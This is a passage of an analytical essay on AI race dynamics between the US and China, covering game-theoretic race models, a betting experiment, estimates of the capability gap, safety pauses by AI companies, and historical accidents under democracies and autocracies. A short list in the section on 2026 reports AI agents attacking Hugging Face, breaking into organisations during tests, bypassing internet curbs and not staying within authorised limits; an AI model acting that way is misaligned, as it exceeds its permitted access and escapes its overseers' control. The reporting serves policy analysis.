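Enmity measures how much the leader's identity matters to the racers. A government that values its own lead at 1 and the other country's at 0.6, as in the earlier calculations, has an enmity of 0.4. If the gap between the racers is 0.1, the risk of disaster is 75 percent. If the government valued the other country's lead at 0.9, its enmity would be 0.1, and the leader could be completely safe at the same gap. So the more strongly both sides believe that it matters who wins, the more dangerous the race becomes, whether or not they are right.

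Winning such a race can be worse than losing peacefully. In the example with an enmity of 0.4, the winner has a 25 percent chance of a future worth 1, so winning is worth 0.25. It could have had a future worth 0.6 by letting the rival build AI with full precautions and no competition.

Someone who accepts the irrelevance argument because they expect every superintelligence to escape control can still have high enmity, since they may think that a future under the rival's control would be terrible. That person disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues about whether precautions work, because in their model a team that takes full precautions is certain to avoid disaster.

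Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation for two teams uses only the laggard's. The laggard is willing to take risks to stop the leader, so the leader has to be less careful. If the United States is ahead, the danger therefore depends on how bad Chinese leaders think an American victory would be. American officials who say that the winner will dominate the loser may raise China's enmity and leave their own developers less room to be careful.

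Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare an AI race to the Cold War attitude "Better dead than Red". People who held it thought defeat by communism would be worse than nuclear war, and officials who thought similarly about AI might accept a considerable risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Taken literally, the slogan means an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their model. With two teams, raising enmity above 1 would make no difference to the leader's safety, because a laggard with an enmity of 1 already takes no precautions. But a government that preferred disaster to defeat might also sabotage its rival or start a war, and the model includes neither option.

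Sharing the prize reduces enmity. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to donate much of any enormous profit to good causes. If the gap is 0.25 and enmity is 0.5, the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If both companies pledge half the prize, and each considers the donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls to about 0.31 and the risk to 20 percent. The winner gives up part of its prize, but its expected payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.64 because disaster is much less likely. The loser's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.44.

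This works only if the laggard believes the promise. Bova and colleagues admit that a company with an enormous windfall might be powerful enough to interfere with the courts and keep the money. A government with a superintelligence would be even harder to hold to its promise.

### Whether two countries would hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and developing it faster with less attention to risk. In the basic version, the countries choose once and at the same time, have the same information and agree about the dangers. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and that country will gain more from it than the other.

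They find that countries are more likely to speed up if they think the benefit of being first outweighs the added danger. Both can then get stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, where neither will slow down on its own even though both would be better off if they slowed down together.

As an example with placeholder numbers, suppose each country values its own lead at 1 and the other's at 0.6. Each has a 50 percent chance of leading if they move at the same pace, and speeding up alone raises a country's chance to 70 percent, a gain of 0.08 (20 percent of the 0.4 difference). If each country that speeds up also adds danger that leaves both countries worse off by 0.05, each will speed up whatever the other does. Both then still have a 50 percent chance of leading, but each is 0.10 worse off than if neither had sped up. If they valued each other's leads at 0.9, a country would gain only 0.02 by speeding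 up, which is less than its 0.05 loss from the added danger, so neither would do it.

Katzke and Futerman think the game is a trust dilemma instead, in which each country would hold back if it expected the other to. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show that both descriptions can be right under different conditions. Their model has four variables:

- how far the leader is ahead
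- how much better it is to win than to lose safely, from 0 to 1
- how bad it would be to lose control, compared with the value of winning
- how unpredictable the race is

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each country either pauses, which removes the risk, or races, which brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. Racing gives a country a speed advantage of 0.15, in the same units as the gap. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues let the harm from a catastrophe exceed the value of winning, so a country can fear losing control more than it wants to win.

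They call the four possible situations Preemption (both race), Trust (both pause if each expects the other to, but otherwise both race), Subversion (the leader pauses and the laggard races) and Safe Harmony (both pause). The table applies their formulas to a fairly predictable race in which losing safely is worth nothing. It shows how bad losing control must be, as a multiple of the value of winning, to produce each situation.

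| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Trust and Safe Harmony favour a pause by both countries. A clear lead can prevent this, because the laggard may have more to gain from racing. For example, suppose the gap is 0.2 and losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good. If both countries pause, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises to 38 percent, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to about 6 percent. The laggard accepts that risk because it would probably lose the race otherwise. The leader already has a good chance of winning, so it prefers to avoid the risk.

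Here too, a pause is easier when the countries think it matters less who leads. They are much less tempted to race if losing would not be so bad, provided no one loses control of AI. For two equal countries, a pause by both becomes stable when losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. That threshold falls to 0.8 if the loser still gets 30 percent of what the winner gets, and almost to zero if the loser gets 60 percent.

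In the formulas, however, if both countries pause, one still wins and has a safe superintelligence. Pausing therefore resembles careful development more than a moratorium on building superintelligence. The 15 percent figure is also an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys that asked researchers how likely AI was to end very badly, not how much danger a race would add. Two members of Roussel's team work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and their paper has not been peer reviewed.

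Some argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. As evidence, they cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. But public worry may not change what a president thinks. Even if leaders now fear losing control more, they may also value winning more, as President Trump's slogan about winning AI suggests, and that would make them less willing to pause.

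### Races that last for years

Companies and governments can watch each other and change their pace, but most of the models above let them choose only once. The exception is a second version of the RAND model, in which countries can change their strategies over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate that neither company controls. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced company's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, the risk rises as AI gets further ahead of safety research, and a disaster would end both companies' profits for good.

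In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing AI companies, both race if the risk of disaster is low. If the risk is high, only pacing is stable, meaning that the leader stops once it gets too far ahead of safety research. At risk levels in between, either can happen. These results hold even though the companies care only about profit, not about the harm a disaster would do to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

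Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced and by 5 percent a year if they kept pace with safety research. Racing together would earn them more only if it added danger equivalent to a steady risk of less than about 5 percent a year. Above that level, both would be better off keeping pace with safety research, but they may race anyway unless the risk is much higher.

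A greater danger can therefore make companies more careful, provided they know about it. If they underestimate it, they will race when they would have preferred to slow down. Faster progress in safety research also makes companies more likely to develop AI no faster than that research allows, because they give up less by doing so.

Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a company that secretly breaks the pace can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information was usually dangerous, but a team in their older model can't respond to anything its rival does later, so knowing that the rival is close only gives it a reason to cut corners. When companies can respond to each other's cheating, each has less reason to cheat. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar problem. When the risk is high,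 each company would stop if its rival did, but if they can't observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to stop.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how a common speed limit would change the risk of catastrophe. In the scenario, three American companies start with AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If each puts half of its computing power into making AI more capable, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would suit the companies best, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent.

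If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow somewhat too, but the risk would still be 57 percent. Gan calculates that this would achieve only 27 percent of the risk reduction from the common rule. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 percent, would reduce the risk to 54 percent. The companies would be safer at any given speed, but they would race faster, which would undo part of the benefit.

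The 75 percent comes from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at the speed in that scenario. The model therefore shows how much a common rule would help if a race were that dangerous, not whether it would be. If the starting risk were 25 percent, the rule would reduce it to about 4 percent.

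The benefit of slowing down also depends on safety research continuing. Gan finds that if researchers learned nothing, a slower pace would increase the danger, because people would spend longer with unsafe AI. Under the common rule, the companies would use less than a thousandth of their computing power to make AI more capable, which is close to a halt. They would get there in 69 months only because Gan assumes that their computing power keeps doubling every six months.

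### A race between paid volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the rest had run out of time or failed a test of the rules. Each participant played the head of a company competing against one other participant's company.

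In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After at least five rounds, the race ended at a random time and the player ahead won a prize worth £2. The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was highest, at 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group, for a player who had always chosen Unsafe, and half as high for one who had chosen it half the time.

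Participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 percent or 90 percent, though the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. People's general willingness to gamble did not predict how they played, contrary to the researchers' other prediction.

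The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better. In the simpler analyses, players had more than twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that unsafe development can spread because safety becomes a disadvantage when a competitor gains speed. But they did not plan this analysis in advance, and they caution that it does not show that one round's choice causes the next.

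The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, one of the two full analyses found that players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). The other did not clearly support it (p = 0.113). In simpler versions of the analyses, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness than that falling behind makes them reckless.

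The study also can't show that competition makes people take more risks, because every participant had a competitor. That would require a comparison with people who developed the same technology alone. An unsafe winner in the study could lose only their own money, whereas a government that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger its rival as well. This might make governments more careful than the participants were, but it might not, since each government would still bear only part of the worldwide harm its haste could cause.

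### How far this applies to governments

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that many people with their own interests shape a country's decisions, and that an American president may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interests. A president might join a race to avoid looking weak even if the country should pause according to the formulas. Chinese officials might similarly do what they think Xi Jinping wants.

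Companies inside a country also race each other. In Gan's model, the risk reaches 75 percent with no foreign rival, so neither beating China nor having China drop out would remove the danger. The American government could impose a common rule on American companies but not on Chinese ones, and it might be reluctant to impose one if it thought Chinese companies would then catch up.

In most of these models, both sides also have the same view of the danger, but real governments may disagree. If one government thinks losing control of AI is a serious risk and the other considers it science fiction, the sceptical one may race no matter how much the worried one wants to stop. Convincing the sceptical government would then do more for safety than further alarming the worried one.

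The authors chose the numbers, so the exact percentages are not forecasts. The finding that a race is more dangerous when the prize for winning is larger depends less on those numbers, but it does depend on the assumption that safety precautions slow developers down. Brundage doubted this assumption years ago, since customers may prefer safe products. If precautions made AI more useful as well as safer, a race might encourage developers to take them. That seems more likely for chatbots that customers can compare than for a superintelligence that a government builds in secret and can test properly only by using it.

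## Whether the country ahead would spend its lead on safety

In most race models, a leader becomes safer as its rival falls further behind, because the leader uses its larger lead to take precautions. A real government might use that lead differently, for instance to build a more powerful AI sooner.

### Cashing in a lead

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a country can use part of its lead to make AI safer. Once AI systems do most AI research, he expects progress to be so fast that developers may have to pause at critical moments, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can trust their newest systems. They could instead keep going but move much of their computing power from making AI more capable to alignment research. Either choice would let a rival catch up. He thinks a country two years ahead could give up some of its lead in this way, but one only two months ahead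 would almost certainly keep racing.

This argument depends on the size of the lead, not on national character. By this reasoning, an American lead is safer only because a Chinese one would probably be narrow. A Chinese government that somehow had a two-year lead would have far more time for safety than an American government that was two months ahead.

A leading country can use only part of its lead for safety, since no government would want to give up all of it. The realistic choice, which came up again in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, is between a China 6 to 12 months behind and a China 3 to 6 months behind. If the United States insisted on staying at least three months ahead, the first would leave three to nine months for safety and the second three months at most. A policy that adds only a few months to the lead can therefore multiply the time available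 for safety. One participant in that discussion favoured policies that help America stay ahead partly because a country with a large lead can slow down without anyone else's agreement.

How much of its lead a government would want to keep depends on how valuable it thinks the lead is. Aschenbrenner also writes that a lead of only months could be militarily decisive, since one side might have roughly human-level AI while the other has something far beyond it. A president who believed this would be reluctant to spend even a few months on safety. A president with a two-year lead would have more time to spare, but could still decide to finish two years early.

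A country can also lose its lead before using it for safety. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their most important methods, or a finished AI system. If China stole an AI that could do AI research and the United States then paused for six months, China could use the same AI during that time with less caution.

### How long the lead is

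The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) has compared the two countries' models directly. Two other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. One is *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The other is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The strongest open models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American, so this comparison is a rough substitute for comparing the countries.

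All three estimate how many months earlier the leading models had reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro and the GLM models in the table are Chinese.

| Published | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models overall | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and released American models in five subjects | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models overall | 4 months |
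| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models on hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |

DeepSeek's own results would put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI also used private tests, which developers can't easily prepare a model for, and found V4 Pro about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, then eight months old. On one mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 96 percent, close to the 99 percent scored by GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the race, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. Its estimate covers only released models, so it leaves out any that developers in either country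 have kept private. CAISI later found GLM-5.2, from June 2026, about level with an American model from December 2025, which suggests a gap of six months.

Epoch AI's overall figure would be misleading if Chinese companies kept their best models closed, but its data show little sign of this among released models. In spring 2026, Alibaba's closed model Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149 on Epoch's index of general ability, slightly below the 152 scored by Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.

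The four-month figure may still be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests, and argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If that applies to Epoch's index, the gap would be closer to eight months, which is about what CAISI found. But people who run private tests often use open models hosted by outside companies, and if those companies run the models badly, the gap will look larger than it is.

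UK AISI put the gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it had apparently narrowed by July 2026. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven behind on a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute warns that these results don't measure other abilities. They also don't show whether open models will match the unusually large gains of two American models in April 2026.

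Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3, in July. It beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of building web pages and apps, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. But a model can be excellent at web design and still be months behind at other things. The British and American institutes then tested K3's hacking ability together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it failed at the hardest steps of turning Chrome browser flaws into working attacks.

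The cash-in argument depends on how many months would separate an American superintelligence from a Chinese one, which nobody can measure yet. The American lead looks longer when measured by computing power than by current models. In November 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he considered equivalent to a lead of one or two years.

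If the estimates from released models are right, a six-month stop would use up most or all of the lead. If CAISI's figure of eight months is right, the stop would leave two months, a lead that Aschenbrenner thinks is too short to leave room for safety. With the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks democracies could secure, it would leave 6 to 18 months.

A pause might shorten the lead by less than this if the rival relies on copying. Alexander thinks that most advances in one country soon reach the other, through ordinary diffusion or theft. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. If half of a rival's progress came from copying and the leader released nothing during a six-month pause, the lead might shrink by only about three months. Withholding releases would not slow a rival that had already stolen what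 it needed.

### What safety measures cost in time

The country ahead can also take precautions without stopping AI development. Alexander examined the main American AI safety bills of 2025, which would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimated that such testing might cost $25 million, while training OpenAI's next major model might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested that the total would be 1 percent of training costs. He added another 1 percent for possible later rules, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

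On Alexander's figures, a 2 percent increase in costs would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage is worth one or two years, and equal percentage changes in computing power are worth equal amounts of time, the rules would shorten the United States' lead by three to six days. Alexander also considers that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might eventually be ten such burdens. One 10 percent increase in costs would shorten the lead by two weeks to a month. Ten compounding increases would shorten it by five to ten months, enough to remove the lead that CAISI or Epoch measured.

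Alexander thinks chip exports matter far more than safety rules. He cites a projection that letting American companies sell advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in computing power to about twofold. By the same conversion, a fall from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. A company that must report how it protects its models has more reason to guard them against Chinese spies as well as rogue AI, and tracking chips would make smuggling harder.

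The estimate is rough, but the delay would have to be many times longer for these rules to decide the race. That is a good answer to people who reject all safety rules because of China, but it doesn't show that the leading country would agree to a six-month stop, which is at least 30 times as long. A government that won't accept a delay of a few days seems unlikely to accept one of several months.

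### Whether leaders slowed down in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic made a version of the cash-in argument part of its policy when it weakened an earlier promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That competitor could be another American company.

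That matters because American companies were barely ahead of one another. On 5 February, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 155 and 156 on the Epoch AI index. Two weeks later, Google released one that scored 157. Open models have been about eight points behind the leading closed ones on average this year. So the United States was several months ahead of China, but none of these companies had much of a lead over the others to use for safety in the month when Anthropic changed its policy.

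Critics of the cash-in argument can reasonably say that such a lead doesn't give any company time to slow down on its own. If one American company stopped for six months, its customers would move to an American rival long before a Chinese company caught up. The country could use its lead for safety only if its main companies slowed down together. Gan's model of three American companies also supports this conclusion.

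Even so, companies with close rivals at home did slow down in 2026:

- OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused higher-risk training for several weeks. It had earlier disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.
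- In September OpenAI paused training and most other work with its most capable models, until it was confident of having better safeguards. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes the incident that led to this.
- OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

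So competition at home does not rule out every pause. But the training pauses at both companies came after incidents. The shelved release is closer to what Aschenbrenner had in mind, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model. In August, OpenAI had also paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls, because it couldn't rule out that the model had a critical level of hacking ability. Both were precautions, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have taken either because it was ahead. It would have had the same reasons to stop if a Chinese company had been two weeks behind, although it might have been less willing to act on them.

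The one pause of known length was also short. It lasted two weeks, which is about 6 percent of an eight-month lead or 12 percent of a four-month one. China has had no overall lead, so the year's events can't show how the two countries differ in using one.

On 12 September Amodei, whose company had dropped its promise seven months earlier, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do alone. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, but his specific pledge was also about evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, even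 though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. The executives who wanted to slow down were asking for the coordination that a company would need to do so without a clear lead.

The federal government could require every American company to slow down at the same time, but President Trump has refused to do so. In late September, days after saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He also spoke of the lead as something to keep, saying that the United States is leading China "and will continue to do so", according to Rendall and colleagues.

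Aschenbrenner could reply that 2026 was too early to spend the lead. He wants to save it for the middle of an intelligence explosion, when a few months of alignment work might matter most. A government could refuse to slow down now and still stop then. But that is also when giving up a few months would seem most dangerous, so a promise to stop later is hard to rely on. The promise would be easier to believe if the government decided in advance which test results would make every American company stop, and for how long.

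## How democracies and autocracies have handled dangerous technologies

A promise to stop when a test goes badly is useful only if the people who see the result report it and someone with authority acts on it. Nobody can yet check how the United States or China would do this with a superintelligence. But democracies and autocracies have both run nuclear reactors, large dams and pathogen laboratories for decades, and both have had serious accidents.

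A country's political system could affect how it handles a dangerous technology in several ways:

- Engineers and local officials may pass bad news up to the people in charge, or keep it to themselves.
- Journalists, courts and scientists may be free to expose a danger that the people in charge would rather hide.
- A government may or may not be able to order a halt and get people to obey it.
- Military secrecy may cancel whatever differences there would otherwise be.

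People tend to expect democracies to be better at hearing about danger and autocracies to be better at stopping it.

### Four pairs of accidents

The table pairs American accidents with Soviet or Chinese ones that involved a similar technology.

| Accident | Harm | When the public learned of it | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor, Pennsylvania, March 1979 | No clear deaths; very small radiation doses outside the plant | The same morning | Better training for operators, and an industry body to inspect plants |
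| Chernobyl reactor, Soviet Ukraine, April 1986 | About 30 deaths within months; thousands of later thyroid cancers | Almost 3 days later | Safer control rods, and a treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents |
| Anthrax at a government health laboratory, Atlanta, June 2014 | About 80 staff possibly exposed; nobody fell ill | Within about a week | A temporary halt to shipments from the agency's high-security laboratories |
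| Anthrax from a military plant, Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, April 1979 | At least 68 deaths | 13 years later, for an official admission | Little; the Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons |
| Teton Dam, Idaho, June 1976 | 11 deaths | As it happened | A review of federal dams, and national safety guidelines |
| Banqiao and dozens of other dams, China, August 1975 | About 26,000 drowned; perhaps 170,000 or more dead, counting famine and disease | 30 years later, for the official toll | Stronger dams and better flood forecasting |
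| Hanford plutonium plant, Washington State, December 1949 | Radioactive iodine over nearby farms and towns; health effects disputed | 36 years later | Studies of the doses people received, and years of lawsuits |
| Mayak plutonium plant, Soviet Union, September 1957 | About 10,000 people moved from their homes; deaths unknown | 19 years later from an exile, 32 from the government | A Russian compensation law in 1993 |

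Politics explains only part of why the autocracies' accidents killed far more people. The typhoon that destroyed the Banqiao dam dropped more than a metre of rain in three days on a poor and crowded region. The Teton dam failed on a dry morning in thinly populated country, after workers had spotted the leak and warned the towns downstream. Three Mile Island's reactor had a strong containment building and Chernobyl's did not, though nobody outside the Soviet government could challenge the decision to build without one. The anthrax accidents are even less comparable, since one happened at a weapons plant and the other at a civilian laboratory 35 years later.

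We can learn more about politics from the delays before disclosure. These delays differ enormously between democracies and autocracies for the reactors, the dams and the anthrax, but hardly at all for the plutonium plants.

### Whether bad news travels upward

The Soviet Union had warnings before Chernobyl. In 1975 a reactor of the same type near Leningrad suffered a partial meltdown, and in 1983 tests at a plant in Lithuania showed that lowering the control rods could briefly raise the power instead of cutting it. The designers knew of the fault but never properly explained it to the people running the reactors. On 26 April 1986 the power surged at Chernobyl after the crew pressed the emergency shutdown button, which lowered the control rods.

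American companies also had a warning before Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut off cooling water that the reactor needed. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged his employer to alert other plants. The company still had not done so 18 months later, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and the operators there made the same mistake.

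The United States and the Soviet Union each ignored a mild accident whose lessons could have prevented a worse one, but they differed in how quickly they acknowledged the causes. Within seven months of Three Mile Island, a presidential commission had reported that an engineer's warning was ignored. Soviet officials told an international meeting in August 1986 that the operators at Chernobyl had broken the rules, and the reactor's design did not get its full share of the blame until the early 1990s.

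Dam builders in both China and the United States also ignored warnings. The Chinese hydrologist Chen Xing wanted more gates at Banqiao to let floodwater out, and lost his position after criticising how officials were building dams. In the United States, government geologists worried about earthquakes near the Teton site, but their superiors spent months softening the memo before sending it, although an earthquake did not destroy the dam. The geologists kept their jobs, which may be the more important difference, because seeing Chen lose his position could have discouraged others from reporting problems.

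An autocracy can be badly deceived in this way. The economist Amartya Sen, in *Development as Freedom* (1999), describes how local officials in China exaggerated their harvests during the Great Leap Forward. At the height of the famine, which killed tens of millions of people, the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

China's leaders have tried to make outbreaks harder to conceal. The first known patient with SARS, a severe lung infection, fell ill in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization for 12 weeks. In April 2003 a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than the government admitted. The government then dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor, and raised its count of cases in Beijing from 37 to 339. It also set up a computer system that let hospitals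 report unusual infections to the national authorities without going through local officials.

When Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019, local officials again held back information by restricting what doctors could report, and police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. On 14 January 2020, the national health commission privately told provincial officials that the situation was serious, but the public did not learn that the virus was spreading between people until six days later. The disclosure came much faster than in 2003, but a new reporting system could not remove local officials' reasons for keeping quiet.

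Democracies have milder versions of this problem. In May 2014 staff at the American health agency that had the anthrax accident learned that a flu sample they had sent out was contaminated with a deadly strain of bird flu. The agency's director did not hear of this for about six weeks. Leaders who have the facts may also keep them from the public. In February 2020 President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that Covid was deadlier than flu, while publicly playing it down. Woodward published the recording seven months later.

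### Whether outsiders can expose danger

Sen's best-known claim is that no functioning democracy with a reasonably free press has ever had a major famine. He based it on a comparison of historical cases, not on statistical analysis. His explanation is that newspapers report hunger early and that a government that ignores the reports risks losing the next election. Since independence, India has had no famine on the scale of the 1943 Bengal famine, which happened under British rule. Critics have pointed to smaller food crises in democracies, such as those in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, and whether these count depends on how famine is defined.

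Sen also saw limits to what a free press can prevent. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that ordinary hunger and disease caused so many more deaths in India than in China that the excess matched the toll of China's famine every eight years or so. A sudden famine makes a better news story than children dying a few at a time from poor food and dirty water. A free press may therefore be better at exposing an AI system that attacks a hospital than one that gains influence slowly without breaking anything.

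Journalists in some democracies have warned of catastrophes that happened anyway. Rajkumar Keswani wrote several articles about the dangers of a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, before it leaked gas in December 1984 and killed thousands of people. In Italy, Tina Merlin reported that the mountainside above the Vajont reservoir was unstable. Prosecutors charged her with spreading false news that could disturb public order. A court acquitted her, leaving her free to publish, but the company operating the dam kept filling the reservoir. In 1963 the mountainside slid into the water, and the resulting wave killed about 2,000 people.

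Companies in democracies also conceal things. On the first day of the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner gave state officials reassuring accounts that turned out to be wrong. In 2002 the Japanese power company TEPCO admitted that it had falsified safety records for years. The public learned of this because of a whistleblower, whose name the regulator had passed to the company. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami more than 15 metres high could reach its Fukushima plant, but the company had not built adequate defences when one about that high struck in 2011.

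The Soviet government had to disclose the Chernobyl accident after radiation reached Sweden. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive material on their shoes on the morning of 28 April, Sweden asked for an explanation, and Moscow announced the accident that evening. Unlike radiation, an AI system that behaved badly inside a Chinese data centre might leave nothing for a foreign detector to find. The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak is perhaps a better comparison, because it stayed within the region and Soviet officials could blame it on contaminated meat. The secret police confiscated medical records, but two local pathologists hid some of their notes and tissue samples, which helped to show years later that the victims had inhaled the spores.

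### Whether a government can order a halt

Autocracies have a strong record of emergency action once their leaders are convinced of the danger. In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a Soviet port, apparently after a field test of biological weapons on an island in the Aral Sea. Ten people fell ill and three died. The authorities sealed off the town and vaccinated almost 50,000 people within weeks. After Chernobyl, they moved more than 100,000 people out of the surrounding area in a few months. In January 2020 China closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, three days after admitting that Covid was spreading from person to person.

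But the people who ordered these measures acted only after a disaster had begun. The halt in Wuhan might have been unnecessary if the warning had come a few weeks sooner. This history partly supports Shih's argument that the Party would act firmly against an AI that threatened its power, but the Party would have to recognise the threat first.

Democratic governments can also stop dangerous work. In October 2014, after that summer's laboratory accidents, the American government suspended funding for research that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The suspension lasted three years, though officials exempted some projects. People in democracies may even obey restrictions more readily. Researchers quoted in Democracy Digest compared Covid lockdowns in 111 countries and found that democracies' measures reduced movement and travel more effectively than autocracies' did.

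The clearest case of China stopping first is its grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. One of the aircraft crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia, and the two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March, before any other country's regulator did. The United States waited until 13 March, by which time most of the world had acted. The American regulator had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing, whose sales would suffer from a grounding. China gave up the use of nearly 100 aircraft, but they were another country's product, so the case does not show that China would be as quick to stop one of its own.

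Stopping a dangerous weapons programme is harder when a rival might benefit. After a fatal anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme and built a larger anthrax plant in Kazakhstan. It apparently cared less about the deaths than about staying ahead of the United States, which had given up such weapons in 1969.

### What military secrecy does

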